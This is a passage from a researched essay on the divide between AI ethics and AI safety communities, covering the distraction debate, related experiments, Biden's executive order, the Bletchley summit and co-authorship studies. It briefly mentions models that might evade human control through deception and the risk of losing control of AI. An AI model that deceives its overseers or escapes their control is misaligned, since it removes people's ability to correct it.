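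The charge is partly fair, but critics did make arguments that it leaves out. Bristow and colleagues list several, including that people assigned probabilities to catastrophe without evidence and drew faulty comparisons with nuclear weapons. Richards and colleagues had explained in *Noema* why a rogue AI would need people to keep it running. Häggström then speculated about psychology himself, suggesting that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone equally. This is no better than attributing fear of extinction to the wealth of those who feel it. Many people on the political left also worry about climate change and nuclear war, which threaten both rich and poor, though not equally.

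*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* identifies a second complaint from the catastrophic-risk side, which it calls the "Scoping Argument". Critics who make this argument doubt that anyone can carry out what AI ethics researchers recommend. A developer can try to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but has less idea how to make society less unequal.

The two sides also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. Huw Price and Matthew Connelly raised this issue in *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023), a letter that *Nature* printed in October. They were replying to the journal's June editorial, which had dismissed talk of extinction. Price then developed an earlier essay by the two of them into a journal article, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title is his slogan for their rule that the worse a danger is, the less likely it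 has to be to need attention.

Price took his examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain because missing a heart attack is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In each case, the worse mistake determines who carries the burden of proof. With AI, ignoring a real threat to humanity would be far worse than studying an imaginary one, so Price put the burden on those who wanted to set the threat aside.

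Price considered the objection that this rule would forbid almost anything, since somebody can always imagine a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. He replied that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Even an estimate of 1 in 1,000 for an AI catastrophe is 10,000 times the aviation standard of one serious accident in ten million flights.

The rule gives a convincing reason to investigate, but it relies on experts for the probabilities. Price advised decision-makers to ignore attacks on experts' motives unless those attacks bear on the experts' credibility. Bender and Gebru thought motives did affect credibility here, because some of the people giving the warning ran companies that stood to gain from it. That objection is much weaker against Bengio or Russell than against Altman.

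### Should "safety" cover everything?

Other people on the catastrophic-risk side accepted that present harms were real but did not want to put them under the same heading. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), a Semafor report from March 2024, quoted Yudkowsky as wanting different names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks use it to offer fair loans. He argued that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also asked for precision, saying that anyone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

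The worry was also political. Google's Gemini model had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and conservatives were mocking "woke AI". If "safety" came to include the diversity of generated images, a politician who disliked that could turn against work on bioweapon risks too. Albergotti agreed, and asked readers to imagine the US agency for workplace safety also having to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who scorned extinction risk were broadening the word "safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction.

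Alondra Nelson replied that the word "safety" had been broad from the start. She said university researchers and companies' trust and safety teams first worked out what safe algorithms required, and the UK's AI Safety Institute later narrowed the term to technical problems with future AI. The US government's version covered teenagers' mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers, all of which had some support in both parties. Albergotti, however, says that for most of a decade the phrase "AI safety" belonged to a small group worried about catastrophe. Both accounts can be true, because Nelson was describing work that people could do without calling it "AI safety".

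Yudkowsky's point is a good reason not to give one agency every problem, but it isn't a reason to avoid working together. The United States has separate agencies for workplace accidents and workplace discrimination, and a trade union can campaign on both. Aguirre's institute had signed the joint letter with Encode Justice less than five months before he asked for more precise words.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

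Much of the refusal depended on the claim that warnings about extinction distract from people whom AI is already harming. If so, helping to spread the warnings does damage even if the person doing it also cares about discrimination. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini argued more precisely that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention. Jecker (2024) argued in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that existential risk diverts attention because it grabs headlines.

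Häggström pointed out that more attention to catastrophe could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 20 about catastrophe and 80 about present harms. If the total is fixed and articles about catastrophe rise to 50, those about present harms fall to 50. But if alarm about catastrophe interests editors in the whole subject and the total rises to 160, articles about present harms rise to 110. Only evidence can show which case is closer to what happens.

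The best experimental evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

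Participants read five headlines with short introductions, except for a control group that read none. One group saw only headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only those about its immediate harms, and another only good news about AI. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. People then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

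The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on average ratings, with P values in brackets. A P value measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would produce three or four false alarms even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

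| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
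| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm, whereas distraction would have had the opposite effect. In the third study, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

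One result does fit the distraction claim. In Study 2, people who had read about existential danger rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted P value just missed the threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in Study 3, where the published figures make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it left out Britons and asked each person to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is therefore better supported than their title. Hoes also qualified the claim in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

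In an earlier experiment by Daniel Friedrich, which Häggström cites, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling problems in AI ethics. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response to the Zurich experiments from the catastrophic-risk side, took those experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments measured opinions after a handful of headlines, whereas the public in 2023 read such headlines for months. Participants could also rate every problem as serious, while a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them.

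Warnings about extinction may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. They report that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to confirm this. If they are right, catastrophic-risk campaigners have a selfish reason to talk about present harms. Researchers who study those harms might welcome the help, or suspect the campaigners of using the subject to promote their own cause.

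### Money, searches and legislators' time

At the end of 2023, Erich Grunewald looked outside the laboratory for signs that publicity about extinction had distracted from AI's present harms. He worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the catastrophic-risk side. He compared several measures of support for work on present harms before and after the burst of publicity that spring.

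| Indicator | What happened | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US policy | Biden's October order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights | Most bills never become law |
| UK summit in November | Three of the four roundtables on risk concerned catastrophe, and one covered rights, fairness and democracy | The organisers said other forums were dealing with present harms |
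| Google searches | Of 14 topics, people and organisations, two gained from interest in extinction, two lost and ten showed no clear effect | Something else may have driven both kinds of search |
| Twitter followers | Leading present-harm researchers gained followers faster, with sudden jumps for Bender and Whittaker | Followers are not influence |
| Grants | The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League about $443,000 a year in August 2023, against $114,000 a year in a 2021 grant | Foundations may take many months to change course |

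Searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose, while searches for "copyright" fell and those for "AI ethics" fell very slightly. The grants are the most persuasive evidence against crowding out, because Buolamwini's version of the claim was partly about money. Gebru's institute also received a two-year grant of $1.1 million from Ford that August, after a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. The summit does suggest crowding out, and Grunewald counted it as some evidence.

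Grunewald also considered environmental campaigning, where people seldom complain that climate change distracts from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. The lack of complaints did not reassure him, because hardly any environmentalists care about present damage but doubt future damage, so few would complain even if the distraction were real.

None of these comparisons includes a case without the alarm, and ChatGPT had made the whole subject popular a few months earlier. In the newspaper example, the number of articles on present harms rises from 80 to 110, but if ChatGPT alone would have raised it to 130, the alarm reduced coverage by 20 articles. Häggström thought Grunewald's results pointed quite clearly to a net gain for AI ethics, but he accepted that they could not establish the cause.

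Neither Grunewald nor the Zurich experiments measured how legislators spend their time, which may be the scarcest resource. A committee with room for one AI bill can spend the session on advanced models while voters remain just as worried about biased hiring software. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that catastrophic-risk organisations were better at placing sympathetic people in influential posts, and cite *Politico*'s October 2023 reporting on a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers in Washington. An opinion poll would not detect such influence. Counting the hours that committees and their staff spend on each problem would be a better test of Buolamwini's claim.

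### The refusal in 2026

Critics still make the distraction claim despite the evidence against it. On 31 October 2026 the left-wing news site Truthout published a new version, *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* (Higdon, 2026). Higdon criticizes a wider target than Bender did, blaming promises of utopia as well as threats of doom, and presents the industry's fantasies of technological dominance as a way to hide weak finances and deflect demands for regulation. The Zurich experiments cannot refute this claim about motive, because a company may hope to distract people whether or not it succeeds.

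A week earlier, in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) had accepted that the problems caused by AI were widespread and multiplying but denied that any of them involved "a digital demon that kills us all". This is a disagreement about probability, which no finding about headlines or grants could settle. Grunewald had similarly thought in 2023 that the argument over distraction was itself a distraction from the question of how large each risk is, since people who agreed on that would have little left to argue about.

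Some writers on the left now think the refusal was a mistake. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the left has largely declined to take AI seriously, leaving the debate to the right. In September the socialist magazine Jacobin published an article in which the journalist Garrison Lovely counts both extreme disruption of the labour market and security dangers as existential risks. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) concludes that managing these risks will require challenging the concentrated power of the AI industry. Gebru and Bender had kept their distance from people who warned of catastrophe because they distrusted that industry, but Lovely treats such distrust as a reason to take the warnings seriously.

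## Did governments take up the combined agenda?

Governments took up the combined agenda mostly in words. Politicians could not ignore either group as easily as the groups could ignore each other. Over four days in the autumn of 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on both discrimination and dangerous models, Vice President Kamala Harris proposed a definition of AI safety that covered both, and 28 countries and the European Union mentioned both in a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. But the few binding duties on companies concerned dangerous models, and by mid-2025 the British and American governments had given their AI safety institutes new remits that left out bias.

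### What the order made people do

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (30 October 2023) defined red-teaming to cover discriminatory output as well as unforeseen behaviour, but the duties in the rest of the order were less evenly balanced between present harms and catastrophic risks.

The strictest rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry to serve national defence, to require reports from the developers of these models. Until officials set a different threshold, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer whose model could help make a weapon would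 have to give the government its test results and describe its safeguards, but it could still release the model under this rule.

| Subject | Who had to act | What the order asked of them |
|---|---|---|
| Very large models | Developers | Report training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests |
| Very large computing clusters | Owners | Report their location and computing power |
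| The government's own AI | Federal agencies | Follow minimum practices, including, where appropriate, checks for discrimination, notice to the people affected and human review |
| Hiring software | Department of Labor | Publish guidance for federal contractors within a year |
| Tenant screening | Housing department | Publish guidance within 180 days |
| Mortgage lending | Two financial regulators | "Consider" requiring lenders to check their models for bias |
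| Benefits run by states | Health and agriculture departments | Publish a plan and guidance, covering appeals to a person among other things |

The order's firmest rules on discrimination applied to the government itself. A federal agency whose software selected women at 0.60 times the rate for men would have had to look for the disparity and try to reduce it, but an ordinary employer using the same software had no new duty. An agency running something like the Dutch risk model would have had to tell families about it and let a person reconsider decisions against them, which Dutch parents badly needed. Families could not have enforced these requirements in court, because the order's last section ruled out new legal rights. That section also made the requirements subject to the money Congress provided.

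The imbalance may reflect existing law rather than a lack of concern by Biden about discrimination. Discrimination in hiring and housing was already illegal, so guidance on how old laws applied to new software could still lead to legal cases. Biden had a defence statute for demanding reports from AI developers, but no obvious equivalent for making private employers audit their software. His order did not direct independent regulators, so it could only "encourage" the ones that supervise lenders.

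One provision came close to the single place for reporting different kinds of AI harm that CSET later recommended to Congress. The health department was to set up a programme with voluntary patient-safety organisations to record clinical errors caused by AI, including those that harmed patients through bias. Such a programme might catch a chatbot that recommended the wrong dose. It would probably have missed the bias in the hospital software that Obermeyer's team studied, since no single doctor would have seen it.

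### Two meanings of "existential"

Harris spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day before she joined the summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, often called existential threats because they could endanger humanity. She then asked whether the threat was also existential for an older man when a faulty algorithm threw him off his healthcare plan, or for a family when biased facial recognition put a young father in prison. She proposed that AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk".

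Harris's speech described each group's concern in that group's own vocabulary, which the two groups had usually not done for each other. It did this by using "existential" in two senses, one for harms that can destroy a person's life, such as wrongful imprisonment, and one for catastrophes such as a pandemic. Calling both existential does not help a government that has to choose between preventing wrongful arrests and preventing a pandemic. Harris did not rank them or say how to divide money and staff between them.

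She did announce the $200 million that ten philanthropies had promised for work on present harms. Because the money was private, it did not depend on Congress or commit it to anything. She also announced a US AI Safety Institute to write standards for testing models. Whoever ran the institute would decide whether those standards covered bias. Sunstein had described this problem with agencies that legislators create by agreeing on a vague word.

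### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The UK government defined AI safety broadly but planned to host a summit on a narrower set of risks. Its introduction for participants, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), described AI safety as preventing harm of any kind, at any scale from an individual to the whole world. The summit would concentrate on misuse, such as biological and cyber attacks, and on loss of control. The government thought other international bodies and national policies could better address bias, misinformation and mass automation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies AI's effects on society, had urged the government to use a broad definition at the summit too. The institute's own list of accidental harms included both discrimination in sifting job applications and crashes by self-driving cars.

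The narrow scope was defensible, because the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on present harms and hardly any international body was working on loss of control. But a prime minister's summit attracts more attention than an OECD committee, and officials could have invited the same heads of government to discuss both problems.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covered both present harms and catastrophic risks. The participating countries recognised the need to address human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and called all of these "critically important". They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or accidental, from the most capable models, and said that understanding these risks was "especially urgent".

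Governments promised more on the most capable models than on present harms. They addressed present harms in a paragraph welcoming work going on elsewhere. For the most capable models, they set out an agenda of building shared evidence, developing policies and tools for safety testing, supporting an international research network, and meeting again in 2024. They did not adopt binding rules in either area.

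Discussion at the summit was somewhat broader than its scope. According to the chair's summary from the UK government, participants thought misuse and loss of control "particularly pressing" but also discussed wider social effects at length. Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the roundtable on those effects. Its record in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes an "existential threat to democracy", much as Harris had. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit for the prime minister, later told a UK parliamentary committee that he considered unacceptable bias a safety risk.

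### Who was in the room

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees for the 2023 AI Safety Summit includes 46 academic and civil-society organisations. Some work on AI's present harms, such as the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. Others work on its catastrophic risks, such as the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry organisations, half of them headquartered in the United States.

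No trade union federation was on the summit's guest list, and neither were Amnesty International or the British civil liberties group Liberty. On 30 October, they joined more than 100 organisations and individuals in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They gave examples of people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan, and argued that dealing with such problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". AI Now also signed the letter, although it attended the summit.

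AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation* was a smaller statement from inside the summit, with 12 signatories including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, Alondra Nelson, Deborah Raji and Schaake. They asked governments to enforce existing laws first, then add independent testing, legal liability, redress for victims, and regulators who could punish companies. They said AI safety researchers should be independent of industry, study systems where people use them, and be willing to ask whether AI was the right tool at all. They also noted that the summit had invited only a few civil-society groups and that they could not speak for everyone else.

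The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, also signed. It was the only signatory clearly from the catastrophic-risk side. The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and the Alignment Research Center did not sign, though they may not have been asked.

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors could have accepted most of what the 12 signatories proposed. A week earlier, *Managing AI Risks* had called for licensing and developer liability. Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors, told TIME that governments had accepted the risks were real and were now asking, "What is to be done?" Both documents proposed enforceable law. The groups differed mainly on what to do first. The signatories wanted governments to start with established harms, as groundwork for addressing later dangers, while Bengio and his colleagues did not think the later dangers could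 wait. Governments were offering voluntary measures, so the two groups could have postponed that argument and asked for binding rules together.

### The objection to the word "safety"

Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, thought the combined agenda was a mistake. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) accepted that Harris's definition was clever politics, because governing means holding different interests together. But he feared that once discrimination became a safety problem, the only remedies would be safety-management tools such as standards, audits and reports. Campaigners would then lose the chance to challenge the surveillance and the weakening of workers that, in his view, make AI profitable.

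Chen's evidence came from *The First Civil Right*, a history by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans a "right to safety" from white mobs and defined it as freedom from "lawless violence". This implied that violence by officials was acceptable if they followed the rules. Reformers turned to modernising the police and checking that each arrest followed correct procedure. Chen argues that this helped American prisons to grow.

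A single analogy cannot show that AI policy would go the same way, but parts of Biden's order fit it. The order declared that AI should not encourage undue surveillance of workers, but then asked for reports and best practices for employers. Chen's criticism also applies to some of what the civil-society groups at Bletchley wanted, since independent testing is a form of safety management. However, those groups had left open whether to use AI at all.

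Governments changed the focus of the safety bureaucracy before it had grown very large, which was not quite what Chen had predicted. He expected the bureaucracy to keep growing and absorb its critics. A vice president had defined "safety" in a speech, but that definition did not protect researchers working on present harms when different politicians preferred the word "security".

### The institutes change their names

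Sunak's government had announced the British institute with a remit almost as wide as Harris's definition. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. It had a budget because it grew out of the government's £100 million taskforce.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department would handle those through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, for which his letter gave no budget. The institute would study weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would work on criminal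 misuse with the Home Office. Kyle also warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misused them.

Loss of control therefore stayed on the list, as did some present harms, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The list now included crimes but left out unfairness, which present-harm researchers had studied longest. When software wrongly rejects a job applicant, for example, that is usually not a crime, and no hostile state is involved.

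The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start, Fortune (2025) reported. The summit's narrow scope supports his claim, but the launch announcement does not. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute expressing alarm. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, warned that "superficial scrutiny" could lead to models being approved for military use before they were ready. She asked for independent evaluation, insulated from the UK institute's partnerships with industry. Her statement did not mention bias, and a researcher whose main worry was catastrophe could have endorsed it.

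The change was more abrupt in the United States, where Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). This withdrew the instructions for both the developers' reports and the checks on the government's own AI. A second order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

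In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would make voluntary agreements with companies, test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Its remit mentions neither bias nor loss of control, so catastrophic-risk researchers, like those working on present harms, had lost part of their agenda. Even so, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation as a continuation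 of the institute's core mission. People who mainly wanted the government to test dangerous models had kept most of what they wanted.

By late 2026 the federal government was controlling the release of the strongest models while withdrawing the guidelines that employers had used to check for unequal results. Congress had not passed a general AI law on either subject.

The combined agenda lasted better in research. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, and its first full edition appeared in January 2025. According to Computer Weekly, the report counted bias among the risks from malfunction and described its "concrete harms", including unequal shares of resources and the neglect of some groups' views. It also noted that most systems learn from data that over-represents English-speaking and Western cultures. The report covers both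 hiring software and loss of control, but it does not oblige governments to act on either.

### Defending state laws together

The United States had little federal law on AI, so most binding rules came from the states. In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. The ban would have blocked both laws against discrimination and laws about dangerous models, so both groups had a reason to oppose it.

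Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) announced a letter from more than 140 organisations on 19 May. The privacy group EPIC (2025) quoted a passage from it that named both "existing threats" such as discrimination and "unpredictable safety risks". Two days later, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of technology, published another letter, with 77 signatories. One of its four leaders was Encode, the youth organisation that had written to Congress with the Future of Life Institute in 2023. Common Sense Media and Encode also joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, the digital-rights group Access Now and the teachers' union AFT in asking senators to remove the ban. That letter's main argument was the harm that earlier technology had done to children.

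According to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025), the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led more than 50 civil rights organisations, including the NAACP and Color Of Change, in a separate letter in June. The letter listed algorithmic discrimination among the problems states were trying to solve. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to one on 1 July. Republican governors and state officials had also opposed it, so the result cannot be credited to the letters alone.

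By the time supporters tried to attach a similar ban to a defence bill that autumn, the coalition against it had grown. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) lists parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists among those who wrote to object. The ban failed again, and in December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The clearest case of joint action came on 16 September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm and FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, signed a letter with Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Demand Progress's campaigning arm, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, also signed. They asked the Senate for government-set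 safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further.

Consumer and democracy groups had now endorsed the claim that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", the kind of claim that had divided people in 2023. But the letter does not mention discrimination, and its list of organisations does not include AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League or the NAACP. Public Citizen had signed both this letter and the 2025 civil rights letter, so it is a better example than most of the others of an organisation working on both problems.

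These campaigns were close to the bargains Stix and Maas had recommended. The signatories could defend a state's right to legislate without agreeing on which laws it should pass, and stopping a bill takes less agreement than writing one. The September letter went further by asking for audits and standards, but only for advanced AI.

State officials have been making a similar case. In *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI development* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports that 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress on 24 September for a comprehensive law on AI development. Civil rights advocates were more interested in protecting existing state laws than in a new federal one. Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reported their fear that new federal policies would make it harder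 for states to regulate discriminatory systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), EPIC had contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025 and was still doing so at the end of November.

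## Why did the calls gain so little ground?

By 2026 some campaigners from both groups were signing the same letters to Congress, but researchers had done much less to work together. The 2023 calls would have succeeded if members of the two groups had started writing papers together, which is the easiest sign of success to count, built institutions that both used, or publicly endorsed each other's concerns. Established present-harm researchers rarely gave such endorsements. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the clearest shared institution, but according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, even its calls for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

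### Who writes with whom

*Mind the Gap!*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, draws its sample from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". This let in many irrelevant papers, so a language model checked the titles and abstracts, which left 6,442. One human annotator agreed with the model on 109 of 120 sample decisions, and another agreed on 113.

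The study used the model only to select papers, then scored each paper by its keywords on a scale from 0 for pure ethics to 1 for pure safety. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. Each author's score combined the scores of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, as the share of co-authorship ties that joined two people from the same field. The share was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for ties involving a safety author and 68.2 per cent for ties involving an ethics author. These figures are consistent with about 47 of every 100 ties joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors regardless of field, about 49 of every 100 ties would have joined one of each.

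To test whether chance could explain the division, Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with artificial ones, known as null models. For some, they kept every tie but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors. For others, they kept each author's number of ties but changed whom the ties joined. They made 1,000 networks of each kind, and fewer than one in 100 were as divided as the real one.

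The separation is probably real, but the method exaggerates it because it labels authors using the papers they wrote together. Two people who write a pure safety paper both get safety keywords from it, which makes them look alike. Shuffling the labels cannot correct for this, since it also breaks the link between authors and their papers.

The scoring also means that somebody whose papers contain only safety keywords cannot have written with somebody whose papers contain only ethics keywords, because a joint paper would give both people the same keywords. The 17 crossing ties must therefore involve people who had used both kinds of keyword but whom the calculation put on one side. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used both kinds.

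The keywords are also debatable. "Explainability" counted as safety and "transparency" as ethics, so a study of why a bank's software refuses loans could be classed as either. Many of the safety authors work on jailbreaks or unreliable data and do not necessarily expect a catastrophe.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections between the fields to 5 per cent of papers, but their results table gives the figure for authors instead. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety researchers and ethics researchers. Shuffling the safety and ethics labels lowered the figure only to 86.4 per cent, so the concentration is mostly a feature of the whole network and is weak evidence about the divide.

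Only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five links or fewer, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were shuffled. This is a better sign of separation, but it should be interpreted cautiously because pairs of ethics authors were even less likely to be that close (15.0 per cent).

None of these figures shows whether anything changed after 2023. Roytburg and Miller pooled all six years, so homophily could have fallen from 86 to 80 per cent and still averaged 83. Yearly figures would test the calls more fairly, and they would have to extend past 2025 because joint projects take time to start and publish.

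### How each field treats the other

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what AI ethics and AI safety papers said about each other's field, rather than at who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

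The language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 counted as high. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

| How the paper treats the other field | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers |
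|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing. Safety papers were about twice as likely to treat the two fields as compatible or try to connect them. They also mentioned the other field more often (40 per cent did, against 25 per cent of ethics papers), though usually in passing.

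Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the coexisting safety papers may reflect recent calls for a sociotechnical approach, including Lazar and Nelson's editorial in *Science*. If so, Lazar and Nelson persuaded some safety researchers to put ethical concerns next to their own, but seldom to argue about them. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out work labelled "sociotechnical AI safety", so they may have missed the papers most likely to have answered that call.

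To check the model's scores, the researchers scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had not initially rated as disengaged and 100 chosen at random from those it had. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Agreement was mediocre, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but by then the human judgments were no longer independent of the model's.

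The counts for the small categories are therefore uncertain. If the model wrongly put 2 per cent of the disengaged papers in those categories, that would be 67 papers, more than it counted as bridging in total.

"Disengagement" is also a loaded term. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but the scores do not distinguish refusal from irrelevance. Someone writing about mislabelled training images may have no reason to mention extinction or discrimination. Although the 95.4 per cent figure is good evidence that the fields seldom discuss each other in print, it is poor evidence that this is deliberate.

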